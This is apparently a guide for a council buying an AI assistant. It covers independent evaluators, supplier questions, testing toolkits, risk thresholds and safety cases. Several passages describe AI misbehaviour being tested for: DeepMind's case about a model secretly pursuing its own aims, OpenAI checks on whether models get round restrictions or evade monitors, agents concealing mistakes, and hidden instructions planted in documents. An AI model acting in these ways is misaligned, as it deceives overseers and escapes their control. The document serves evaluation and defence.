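### Whether insiders can be independent

The case for embedded evaluators is that developers can't publish everything a sceptic would need. Anthropic says some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who see it in confidence can tell everyone else whether the company's claims hold up. METR found that the evidence on Anthropic's monitoring looked worse in private, which supports this argument.

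Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria, under which evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government money would be better, but says that neither source exists yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

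METR took no payment for its November assessment, but critics doubt its independence for other reasons. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR disclosed. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR harshly criticized Anthropic's evidence in October, so these ties do not seem to prevent criticism. It has also raised commitments of about $71 million, which should help with staffing. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can't stop a release, though it can publish a warning.

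Critics also object that developers choose how much outsiders see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what the company promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a similar view of the access, but considers the four assessors credible and their planned investigations valuable. That seems a fair judgement of a pilot, as long as OpenAI does not present the pilot as the full access it promised.

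Better access, even the same access employees have, would not make evaluators' tests more reliable. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

Brundage and colleagues respond to several of these objections with a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. One of the first examples was METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models.
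- AAL-2 gives auditors more private information, makes them less reliant on the company's statements, and looks at the whole company as well as its models. The paper recommends it as the next goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take still less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet.

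On this scale, METR's October review looks close to AAL-1, since it used one document that Anthropic had written. The eleven weeks inside the company look closer to AAL-2. The labels would help buyers by making it harder for a developer to call both a brief review and a deep investigation "independent".

The paper also recommends disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Financial auditing shows why such rules are needed but may not be enough. Auditors failed to prevent the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, and conflicts of interest persisted after reforms. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain from more demand for audits but would also be bound by the recommendations.

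The proposal covers companies that develop the most advanced models, not those that only deploy them, so even an AAL-4 audit would not count as approval of the council's assistant. In practice, the proposal would help the council by giving it a more trustworthy starting point for its own tests.

### Questions for a supplier

The council's supplier may be a reseller that has put its own software around another company's model. The council should therefore ask which results come from the developer and which from the supplier, and put these questions to both:

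| Question | An answer that should count | An answer that should count for little |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did you test, and will we get the same one? | The exact version, date and settings | "Our latest model" |
| What was each test meant to show, and which parts of the system did it include? | A specific claim, with a list of the instructions, filters and tools in use | A high score on a well-known benchmark |
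| How many cases did you run, and how did you grade them? | The number of cases and failures, with a sample of replies and the grader's error rate | A percentage by itself |
| What went wrong, and what did you change? | Examples of failures, with results from before and after the repair | "We found no significant issues" |
| Who outside the company tested it? | A named assessor, its full report, and its terms on access, payment and publication | "Independent experts reviewed it" |
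| Are there other assessments that you have not shown us? | A list, with reasons for withholding any of them | A refusal to say |
| What happens when you change the model? | A contract that gives notice, time to retest and a way to keep the old version meanwhile | "We improve the service continuously" |
| How will we hear about a serious fault? | A named contact and a deadline for telling customers | A link to a general status page |

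The second question follows OpenAI's advice that evaluation reports should state what claim a test was designed to support. OpenAI also notes that the software around a model can change how well the model uses tools or recovers from mistakes.

Suppliers may also offer certificates. Anthropic, for example, is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Certification is evidence that the company has proper procedures, but not that a particular model gives safe answers. The council should ask to see the scope of any certificate before giving it weight.

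Some honest suppliers will have results they can't publish. The council can offer to read them under a confidentiality agreement, or accept a statement from a named assessor who has read them. If the supplier refuses both, the council should treat the property those results cover as untested. It can then run its own tests, restrict the assistant so that the property no longer matters, or buy from someone else.

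## How organisations use toolkits, and how to choose among them

When a supplier can't provide evidence about a risk, the council has to produce its own, and can choose from hundreds of toolkits to do so. The OECD's public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI had 939 entries on 31 July 2025, according to *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025) by RAi UK, a publicly funded research programme. RAi UK saw little evidence that any of them was widely used. But researchers have spent several years asking people in industry which toolkits they use and what goes wrong.

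### What practitioners report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account. It reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build or manage AI systems. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, averaging 27 participants per study. Another 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments.

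Before 2022, researchers often had to introduce toolkits such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 to study participants, many of whom had never heard of them. In studies from 2023 onwards, many participants already used such toolkits at work. Some had adapted them, for example by changing SHAP and LIME explanations to show only what their audience needed. Participants liked the toolkits because they no longer had to write everything from scratch.

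Many of these users did not understand the results. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. The council could easily make the same mistake, because its fraud flag passes equalised odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity, and a team that ran all three could report whichever result it liked. In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data.

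More than 100 of the 161 papers described the available aids as too abstract for everyday work. A 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe found that organisations struggled to apply big technology companies' guidelines, largely because the guidelines were not matched to particular stages of building a system. Most fairness toolkits also assess one prediction at a time, so they give chatbot teams little help in judging whether a long conversation became manipulative or included invented facts.

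Even a good toolkit takes time to use, and more than 120 papers reported that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing products. Product teams often set the schedule, which left testers time only for superficial checks. Start-ups had even less time. Some participants feared that their work was turning into box-ticking.

In some companies, work on explaining models won more support once customers asked for it. A council that asks its vendor for test results for each group may therefore help the vendor's testers get the time to produce them.

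This evidence has several weaknesses. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The later studies also recruited different people from the earlier ones, which may explain some of the apparent growth in use. Most of the studies concern models that score or predict, not language models. Five of the nine authors work for Microsoft, which created Fairlearn and PyRIT, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review. They still report many failings in the toolkits, so they do not seem to have been lenient.

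The main limitation of these studies is that they show that people use toolkits, but not that fewer people are harmed as a result. Researchers could test this by giving a toolkit to a randomly chosen half of a large group of teams and counting the faults that reach users in each half.

### How few toolkits come with evidence

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts 226 tools by the role they serve and the stage of work they address. Only 82, or 36%, came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether the tool was usable or effective. Even a made-up case illustrating how to use the tool counted as evidence. Outsiders may have tested some of the other 144 later, but a busy buyer is unlikely to look for those tests.

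The 82 tools mostly serve the people who build models. 78% cover developers' work, but only 18% cover the work of an organisation's leaders. 11% serve the staff who use a system's output, and 10% serve the people the system affects. By stage, 60% cover building the model, 27% monitoring it, 23% deploying it and 17% deciding whether AI is worth using at all. A deployer such as the council therefore has the least help with the decisions it has to make.

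Only two of the 82 cover every stage from the first idea to monitoring. They are Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist and a framework from the US Government Accountability Office that gives auditors questions and procedures. Microsoft's Community Jury is the only one of the 82 that gives affected people a say in whether a system is worth building.

A tool that covers one stage can miss harm that arises at another. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research on a child abuse hotline, where staff who saw the same algorithmic output made different decisions. Testing the scores with AI Fairness 360 could miss unfairness in those decisions.

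Reviews and catalogues can also describe a tool wrongly. In a table of examples, Kuehnert and colleagues say that PyRIT "tracks AI practices", although it is software for attacking language models. A buyer should read a tool's own documentation before choosing or rejecting it.

### Toolkits made of questions and documents

Many toolkits contain no software. In an impact assessment, for example, staff work out whom a system could harm and how, preferably before anyone builds or buys it. OECD's *RAI Institute*, a catalogue entry, describes one in which managers and developers work through a set of controls and sort possible impacts under headings such as fairness, privacy and safety. The organisation must separately estimate how likely and how severe each impact is, and the result depends on the documents it supplies. At the council, staff might learn from such an assessment that a fraud investigation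 could delay a family's rent, but they could not learn from it how often the model flags honest families.

A checklist reminds a team of subjects to consider or duties to assign. Teams often have to rewrite the items to make them useful. Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which data scientists and product managers adapted a fairness checklist and built it into their existing tools. Practitioners in earlier studies had rarely done this.

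RAi UK describes a trial of a similar aid, a pack of cards with questions on 16 aspects of responsible innovation. Delivery managers at Kainos, an IT company, used the cards with their teams and answered a weekly survey for eight weeks. The managers liked the cards, which prompted people to ask whether AI was the right tool for the job. They were mainly concerned about the extra time and how clients might react. The trial recorded the managers' opinions, so it can't show whether their projects became safer.

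A model card is a developer's short summary of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. Organisations can use it to rule a model out, for example if it shows that the developer tested the model only in English. The creators of model cards illustrated them with two hypothetical cases. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, later research found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy led people to overlook other harms.

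Some questionnaires assess the organisation instead of the system. The British government's AI Management Essentials, for example, reviews how an organisation manages AI and does not assess its products, so a good score has the same limits as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Catalogues help buyers find tools but usually do not rate them. The OECD says it has not vetted or endorsed the tools it lists, and its entry for the impact assessment described above contained no examples of use. A listing in the OECD's catalogue is therefore almost no evidence that a tool is good, even if the vendor advertises it.

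### What happened when deployers worked with testers

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms in 2025. It shows what organisations test when they can choose. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) explains that each pair had to test the complete application, and that the tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed it.

The pairs began with the risks that mattered most to the deployer. At least 15 of the 17 deployers gave priority to the risk of inaccurate or unreliable answers, but their other concerns varied. The maker of a tool for screening job candidates worried about bias, and its tester compared selection rates by sex, by race and by the two together. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered. Fourtitude, which makes customer-service chatbots in Malaysia,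 was concerned about offending religious, cultural or racial sensitivities.

Standard benchmarks helped little with most of these concerns, and only five pairs used them. Ten pairs simulated unusual situations, nine used test data made for the particular application, and seven used red teaming. For a chatbot about road safety, the tester had a language model write questions from the document that the chatbot relied on. This produces many questions with little effort, but it will miss users' questions about topics the document leaves out.

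AI Verify Foundation reports that running tests and calculating scores was easy compared with deciding what to test and how to interpret the results. No deployer had the right test data ready. Testers often couldn't see what happened inside the application, and they needed a lot of time from subject experts. Some applications gave different answers to the same question, which made results hard to repeat.

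The organisers did not ask to see the results, so the pilot provides no evidence about how many faults the testers found or whether anyone fixed them. The participants were also volunteers, and the testing firms had a service to sell. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them with limited groups of users, so most pairs were checking a system that people had started to rely on.

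Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent programme in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. That month a minister announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. Accreditation could help a buyer find a competent tester, but the buyer would still have to decide what to test.

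### A method for choosing

The council should start with its list of harms, because a team that starts with a tool tends to test whatever that tool can measure. For each harm, staff write down the claim they would like to be able to make, such as "the assistant gives the right savings limit" or "residents in crisis reach a person". They then decide what kind of evidence would support it:

- For a claim about how often ordinary answers are wrong, the council needs a test suite or a replay of real enquiries.
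- For a claim about withstanding people who try to cause a failure, it needs adversarial testing.
- For a claim about treating groups equally, it needs scores, known outcomes and each person's group.
- For a claim about what residents understand or do, it needs a trial or a pilot.
- For a claim about the model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, it needs results from the developer or an outside assessor.
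- For a claim that someone is responsible for a task, it needs documents, and a checklist can help to find the gaps.

Some claims will have no ready-made test. *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) found many benchmarks for bias and toxic language but few for privacy or for failures of whole systems that act on their own. IMDA recommends no public benchmark for biased decisions or data leaks, because the right test depends on the organisation's rules and on the data its system can access. When no toolkit covers a claim, the council should write its own test or record that it has no evidence, rather than drop the claim.

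Next, staff rule out tools that won't work with their system. A tool may need a model file or group data that they don't have, or it may not cover the languages their users write in. In one of Singapore's later tests, a bank's technology company had its internal chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A council whose residents write to its chatbot in Polish or Welsh would learn little about those conversations from attacks written in English.

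The council can then compare the remaining tools by planting faults. Someone who will not run the tools makes a copy of the assistant and adds, say, 12 faults, such as last year's savings limit, a wrong helpline number, a filter that blocks any message containing the word "violence", and a hostile instruction hidden in a guidance page. Testers run each tool on the faulty copy and on an untouched one, without knowing which is which. The results from the faulty copy show which planted faults each tool finds. Staff check every problem reported in the untouched copy, because it could be a false alarm or a real fault that nobody knew about.

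Suppose tool A finds nine of the 12 faults, tool B finds seven and tool C finds five. If B finds only faults that A also finds, while C finds all three that A misses, the council should pair A with C, even though B finds more faults than C. Twelve faults are too few for a precise comparison, and even a tool that finds all of them could plausibly miss up to 22% of similar faults. As when testing graders, some of the planted faults should be subtle.

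Finally, the council checks four practical matters:

- Upkeep: The date of the last release and the number of unanswered bug reports show whether anyone maintains a tool. Written guides go out of date too. RAi UK describes a team that produced a guide to transparency rules for small firms but lacked the capacity to keep updating it.
- Ownership: If a tool's owner also sells the model under test, the council should use a second tool from someone else.
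- Data handling: A tool that uses an outside model as a grader sends the assistant's replies to that model's provider. Testers should use invented residents unless a contract covers real data.
- Skills: A free tool that takes a £500-a-day specialist ten days to set up costs £5,000 before the first test.

### The main tools compared

| Tool | Most useful for | Access it needs | Skills it needs | Owner and main caution |
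|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Comparing groups in a scoring model | Predictions, true outcomes and each person's group | Python, basic statistics | Run by its contributors and up to date, but many deployers lack the group data |
| AI Fairness 360 | Group measures that Fairlearn lacks | Much the same as Fairlearn | Python, basic statistics | Linux Foundation; no release since April 2024 |
| SHAP | Explaining individual scores | The ability to run the model | Python | Volunteers; explains the model, not the world |
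| AI Verify | Several tests of a scoring model in one report | The model as a file | Some technical skill | AI Verify Foundation; unsuitable for most online services |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Deliberate attacks on scoring models | Depends on the attack | A machine-learning specialist | Led by IBM; has security flaws, so run it in isolation |
| Inspect | Repeatable tests with the deployer's own questions | A connection to the model or system | Programming | UK AISI; testing a complete application takes extra code |
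| Evaluation Harness | Comparing versions of an open model | Often a model on the tester's own computers | Programming | EleutherAI; tests bare models |
| Project Moonshot | Ready-made and custom tests of an application | A connection to the application | Some technical skill | AI Verify Foundation; its local tests are mostly for Singapore |
| AILuminate | An outside grade on general hazards | The vendor must submit the system | None for the buyer | MLCommons; a grade is not a failure rate |
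| promptfoo | Attacks that suit a particular application | A connection and a description of the application | A little programming | A company that OpenAI agreed to buy |
| Giskard | Questions written from the deployer's documents | A connection and the documents | Python | A French company that also sells a paid version |
| garak | Rechecking known attacks after a change of model | A connection to the model | Command line | NVIDIA; limited to its library of attacks |
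| PyRIT | Custom attacks over several messages | A connection and usually a second model | Python, experience of attacks | Microsoft; needs a specialist to get full value |
| Petri | Deception and similar behaviour | A connection and extra models | Writing realistic scenarios | Anthropic; matters less for a simple chatbot |
| Impact assessment | Finding out whom a system could harm | Knowledge of the service | Time from staff and affected people | Many publishers; cannot measure how often harm occurs |
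| Checklist | Finding duties that nobody has taken on | Policies and records | Time from managers | Many publishers; easy to complete without changing anything |

No organisation needs all of these tools. The council can stop adding them once it has suitable evidence for each claim or has recorded the gap, because someone has to update every extra tool and read its results.

### Three organisations

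Suppose a furniture shop with 15 staff wants to buy a customer-service chatbot that will handle 2,000 chats a month. The shop worries that the chatbot will invent a refund policy, reveal another customer's address or turn away people with reasonable questions. Nobody there can program, and staff can reach the chatbot only through a trial page. The shop should therefore ask the vendor to run promptfoo or garak on the complete product and share the log.

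Staff can do the rest by hand. They take 100 questions from last year's emails, put them to the chatbot and grade the replies, which takes about five hours at three minutes each. Even if every reply is right, the failure rate could be as high as 3%, or about 60 chats a month, so the shop has the chatbot pass all refund disputes to a person. Someone also spends an afternoon trying to get one test customer's details while logged in as another.

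The vendor may instead offer good results from another client. Those results are some evidence, but Fourtitude's later experience suggests they may not carry over to the shop. Fourtitude had another of its chatbots tested for hallucination, data leaks and its handling of sensitive subjects such as religion and royalty. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026* (2025) reports the lesson that a company can't copy safeguards from one setting to another. Hiring a testing firm would probably cost the shop too much, but several of the vendor's customers could jointly ask the vendor to pay for one.

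For its fraud model, the council uses Fairlearn instead of AI Verify because the vendor runs the model online. It runs Fairlearn on its own computers to keep sensitive data in-house. The council writes down which fairness measure it will use, and why, before anyone sees the results. It should also compare combined groups, as the tester of the hiring tool did in Singapore, if it has enough cases in each.

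Fairlearn can't show what investigators do with a flag. The council should give several investigators the same sample of past claims with the same scores and see whether they reach the same decisions. Before any of this, it should carry out an impact assessment with claimants, because the findings might lead it not to buy the model.

The third organisation is a hospital that builds an agent to read specialists' letters and book follow-up scans. The agent could book the wrong patient, choose the wrong interval or follow a hostile instruction hidden in a letter. The hospital controls the whole system and employs programmers, so it can use almost any tool in the table. Standard benchmarks will be little help because few of them cover agents.

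The hospital could use Inspect to run the agent on old letters whose correct follow-up is known, in an isolated copy of the system with dummy patients. In the Singapore pilot, Changi General Hospital's tester similarly used historical data to check summaries of medical reports. The hospital should grade each step as well as the final booking. If a task has six steps and each independently goes right 98% of the time, the whole task goes right about 89% of the time. AI Verify Foundation considers such checks between steps necessary for agents.

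A security specialist can then use PyRIT to hide instructions in letters, and Petri can help test whether the agent conceals mistakes or gets round limits on what it may do. Even if the results are good, the hospital would still need to decide who watches the agent at work. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026), Singapore's government and Google tried out agents for tasks that included social assistance and saw strong potential, but also risks in oversight, security and privacy. The hospital's first pilot should therefore have a clerk approve every booking.

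A bank could use the same tools for an agent that writes to clients, but it would need different tests. Standard Chartered's tester in the Singapore pilot checked how often draft emails contained invented or contradictory statements, and how much the drafts varied when the inputs stayed the same. Another tester altered 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant by removing values and inserting wrong numbers, errors that a bank's agent will also encounter in real records.

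### One standard toolkit or a tailored set

A standard toolkit would spare organisations most of this work. RAi UK found that having so many options can leave buyers unable to decide, and the British government plans a one-stop site for advice on AI assurance. Without a standard toolkit, a small firm may not test at all. If every council ran the same tests, each could compare its assistant with its neighbours', and a vendor could test once for many customers. Nobody could choose a toolkit because it gave the best score.

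The same tests do not suit everyone. IMDA rejects a universal baseline because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. Shared test questions also lose their value if vendors train their models on them, and organisations that all use the same tool will miss the same faults. Standards also have to keep changing. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the consultation draft of IMDA's guide covered four risks. Version 1.0 added a fifth, bias in decision making.

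A tailored set of tests fits the organisation's own harms but takes more expert time. The results are hard to compare with those of other organisations, and an organisation that writes its own tests can make them easy to pass.

The best arrangement is probably to standardise the testing procedure, the reporting of results and a core set of tests for harms that vary little between organisations, such as known attacks. Each organisation would then add its own tests. The British government's testing framework is already modular, and teams combine tests according to the type of system, its use and the level of risk, as CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) explains.

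Councils could also share the work of writing tests. One council might manage to write only 30 realistic messages from residents in crisis. If its assistant handled all 30 correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. If ten councils each wrote 30 different messages and kept them from vendors, every council could test its assistant on all 300, and handling them all correctly would lower that upper limit to 1%.

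## Deciding whether a system is safe enough to use

Once the council has finished testing, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. That decision can't rest on scores alone, because they don't measure how an error affects the person who receives it. If an assistant gets 2% of its answers about library opening hours wrong, a few people make a wasted trip. With the same error rate on deadlines for challenging an eviction, some residents could lose their homes.

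The decision also depends on whether anyone would catch the error, whether the council could put it right, and what residents would do without the assistant. A wrong draft that an officer corrects before sending harms nobody. The council can therefore approve the assistant only for particular tasks and users, with particular safeguards.

### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest method is to set a fixed limit for each harm, such as wrong answers to no more than 5% of questions. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide for companies that build the most advanced models, recommends limits so specific that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a system had crossed one. It also suggests a lower "buffer" limit that triggers action early. The council needs a buffer too, because a test only estimates the true rate. To be 95%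 confident that the true rate is below 5%, the council can allow at most 8 wrong answers in a 300-question test, or 2.7%.

Fixed limits cover only the harms that somebody thought of in advance. The UK government accepts this, and advises companies to also consider unexpected findings and expert forecasts. A system could therefore meet every limit and still fail the review. The limits remain useful because a team whose system fails to meet one has to explain why.

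In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on an upcoming model, Astra, before confirming how dangerous it was. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. By 18 August, it required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and much of that work remained on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not conclude that the model had reached the Critical level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. The early restrictions delayed its research, but a dangerous model would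 have been under weaker safeguards for more than three weeks if OpenAI had waited for that conclusion.

A limit gives less protection if the organisation that set it can also drop it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy promised a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it recommends that all leading developers make a strong case for safety, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy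 v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on. Anthropic's argument about rivals doesn't apply to the council, because nobody will launch a worse benefits assistant for its residents if it waits.

The council could instead compare the assistant with its phone staff. This is realistic, since residents already get some wrong answers, but it can make a poor service the standard. Comparing error rates can also hide a rise in the number of people harmed. If staff get 3.5% of 10,000 calls a month wrong, they mislead 350 people, while an assistant that gets 2% of 50,000 conversations wrong misleads 1,000. But many of the extra 40,000 residents would otherwise have guessed or given up, so the council needs to estimate how they would have fared without the assistant.

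An assistant that uses the wrong page can give the same wrong savings limit to everyone who asks until someone notices, whereas an officer who misremembers the limit misleads only her own callers. The council should therefore also decide how quickly staff must find and correct a wrong answer.

Another method is to weigh expected harm against expected benefit. Suppose the assistant helps 300 residents a month to claim a payment they would have missed, and causes 50 to miss one. If each payment is worth £600, residents gain £180,000 and lose £30,000. But the gains and losses fall on different people, and those who lose may mostly be people who write poor English. The council could compensate them, and the total benefit would still exceed the cost, but money can't make up for a lost home. Since the figures are guesses, the council should also check how wrong they could be before the answer changes.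 Here, if 50 people still missed a payment, the harm would outweigh the benefit only if the assistant helped fewer than 50.

Anthropic's risk reports also include its reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. A company that profits from a release is poorly placed to judge this alone, so outside review matters even more for this judgment than for a fixed limit.

Finally, the council could decide that it will never accept some harms. This rule works better if it covers only what the council knowingly does. For example, the council can refuse to let the assistant ever reject a claim, or to launch it with a known fault that endangers life. A rule against any chance of harm would forbid every service, including the phone line, because any service could contribute to a death. The council therefore still has to decide how much risk it will tolerate from faults that nobody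 has found.

The council can use each of the four methods for a different purpose. It can weigh harm against benefit to decide whether the project is worth doing, ban certain powers and known faults, compare the assistant's ordinary errors with those of staff, and set a fixed limit for severe harm. It can also keep reducing the risk after the assistant meets that limit. The UK government mentions a common standard under which an organisation reduces a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". If a £200 change would halve the number of dangerous replies, the council should make it even if the assistant has already passed.

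### Making the safety case

The council can set out its reasons in a safety case, a structured argument like the one the NHS project on chest X-rays prepared. A safety case contains a claim, the reasoning and evidence that support it, and a list of doubts that could defeat the argument. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers now use it for aircraft and cars (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

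The council's main claim might be that the assistant is safe enough to answer questions about two benefits during office hours. It can divide that claim into parts:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Doubt | Response to the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers are wrong no more often than those of staff | A replay of 3,000 past enquiries | Residents may ask a chatbot different things | Grade a sample of live conversations every week |
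| Residents in crisis reach a person | Crisis messages sent through the filter | Some people only hint at distress | Show a "talk to a person" button throughout |
| The assistant cannot change a claim | A check of its connections and permissions | The supplier may add a connection later | Require the council's consent in the contract |

The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. The replay, for example, supports the first part only if last year's enquiries resemble next year's, however accurate the grading is.

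*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how a safety argument can fail even if the tests are sound. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company reasoned that a model would need both to understand its situation and to act as covertly as the most skilled people, so evidence that it lacked either ability would be enough to rule out such harm.

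DeepMind's case assumed that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. Six reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, looked for severe harm that had required no stealth, and found it. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's case concerned a model with harmful aims, but they still undercut the assumption about oversight. If that assumption is wrong, a model may not need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, and a low score for stealth is less reassuring.

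The reviewers also could not tell what DeepMind meant by "severe harm", or whether the model it assessed included tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also did not explain what would make it invalid, even though developers want to improve some of the abilities it said Gemini lacked. The reviewers praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its argument, which helped them find these gaps.

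### OpenAI's reviews and the problem of "paper safety"

In November 2026, OpenAI described its current reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model goes through three stages and has to pass a safety review before each move. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think training alone can yet make a model behave safely. In the next stage, staff use the model for real work, and it can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI replays past coding sessions and tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and automated attacks,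 and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. If the evidence is not strong enough, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

These reviews resemble safety cases because each assesses whether the evidence supports a particular use. Good results from an isolated research environment would not show that a model is safe with access to company messages. OpenAI does not claim to have complete safety cases yet. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

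A safety case can also be written to justify a decision that managers have already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues see a danger of this in AI because developers often argue that a system is safe only when they are about to deploy it. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash when tested. Ryan Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for AI, thinks they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk from the start of development.

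The DeepMind reviewers share part of this concern. They warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a case that a developer writes about its own product. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used its case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. OpenAI's reviews start before staff use a model for ordinary work, which avoids one weakness, but OpenAI's own staff still produce and judge most of the evidence.

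The council can guard against paper safety by writing down its claim and its doubts before it tests. It can then ask someone outside the project to argue that the assistant is unsafe, as the DeepMind reviewers did when they developed three opposing cases. The council can't spend months on review, but an officer from a neighbouring council could do useful work in two days. She should ask which results would have led the council to say no, because if the team can't name any, the case probably had no influence on the decision.

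### Who decides, and how pressure enters

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a safety committee on the board oversees the decision and can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's governance. These requests are better evidence of the committee's independence than an unused power would be, but they do not show that it would block a release the company badly wanted.

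Anthropic says that since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

Deadlines and competitors often put pressure on these decisions. The Decoder, a news site, described reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Software can run tests faster, but people still need time to work out what the results mean. OpenAI has also said it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. It promised to do this cautiously and publicly.

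At the council, the pressure would be more ordinary. The council leader may have announced a launch date, or the supplier's discount may end in March. The project team may have spent most of its budget and feel that rejecting the system would waste the money. Setting the thresholds before the results arrive helps, because the team then has to be open about any change to them.

The council also needs someone with the authority to block the launch. This person shouldn't manage the project or depend on its success for promotion, and shouldn't have to prove that the assistant will hurt people. In OpenAI's monitoring, staff are similarly expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. The council could likewise decide not to launch if evidence about a severe harm is missing.

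Anyone who disagrees with the decision should be able to record their reasons. Suppose a welfare rights adviser thinks the crisis tests used unrealistically clear messages. The official should write a reply beside her objection. If the assistant later misses a resident's vague plea for help, the council will know it was warned and can check whether the reply was reasonable.

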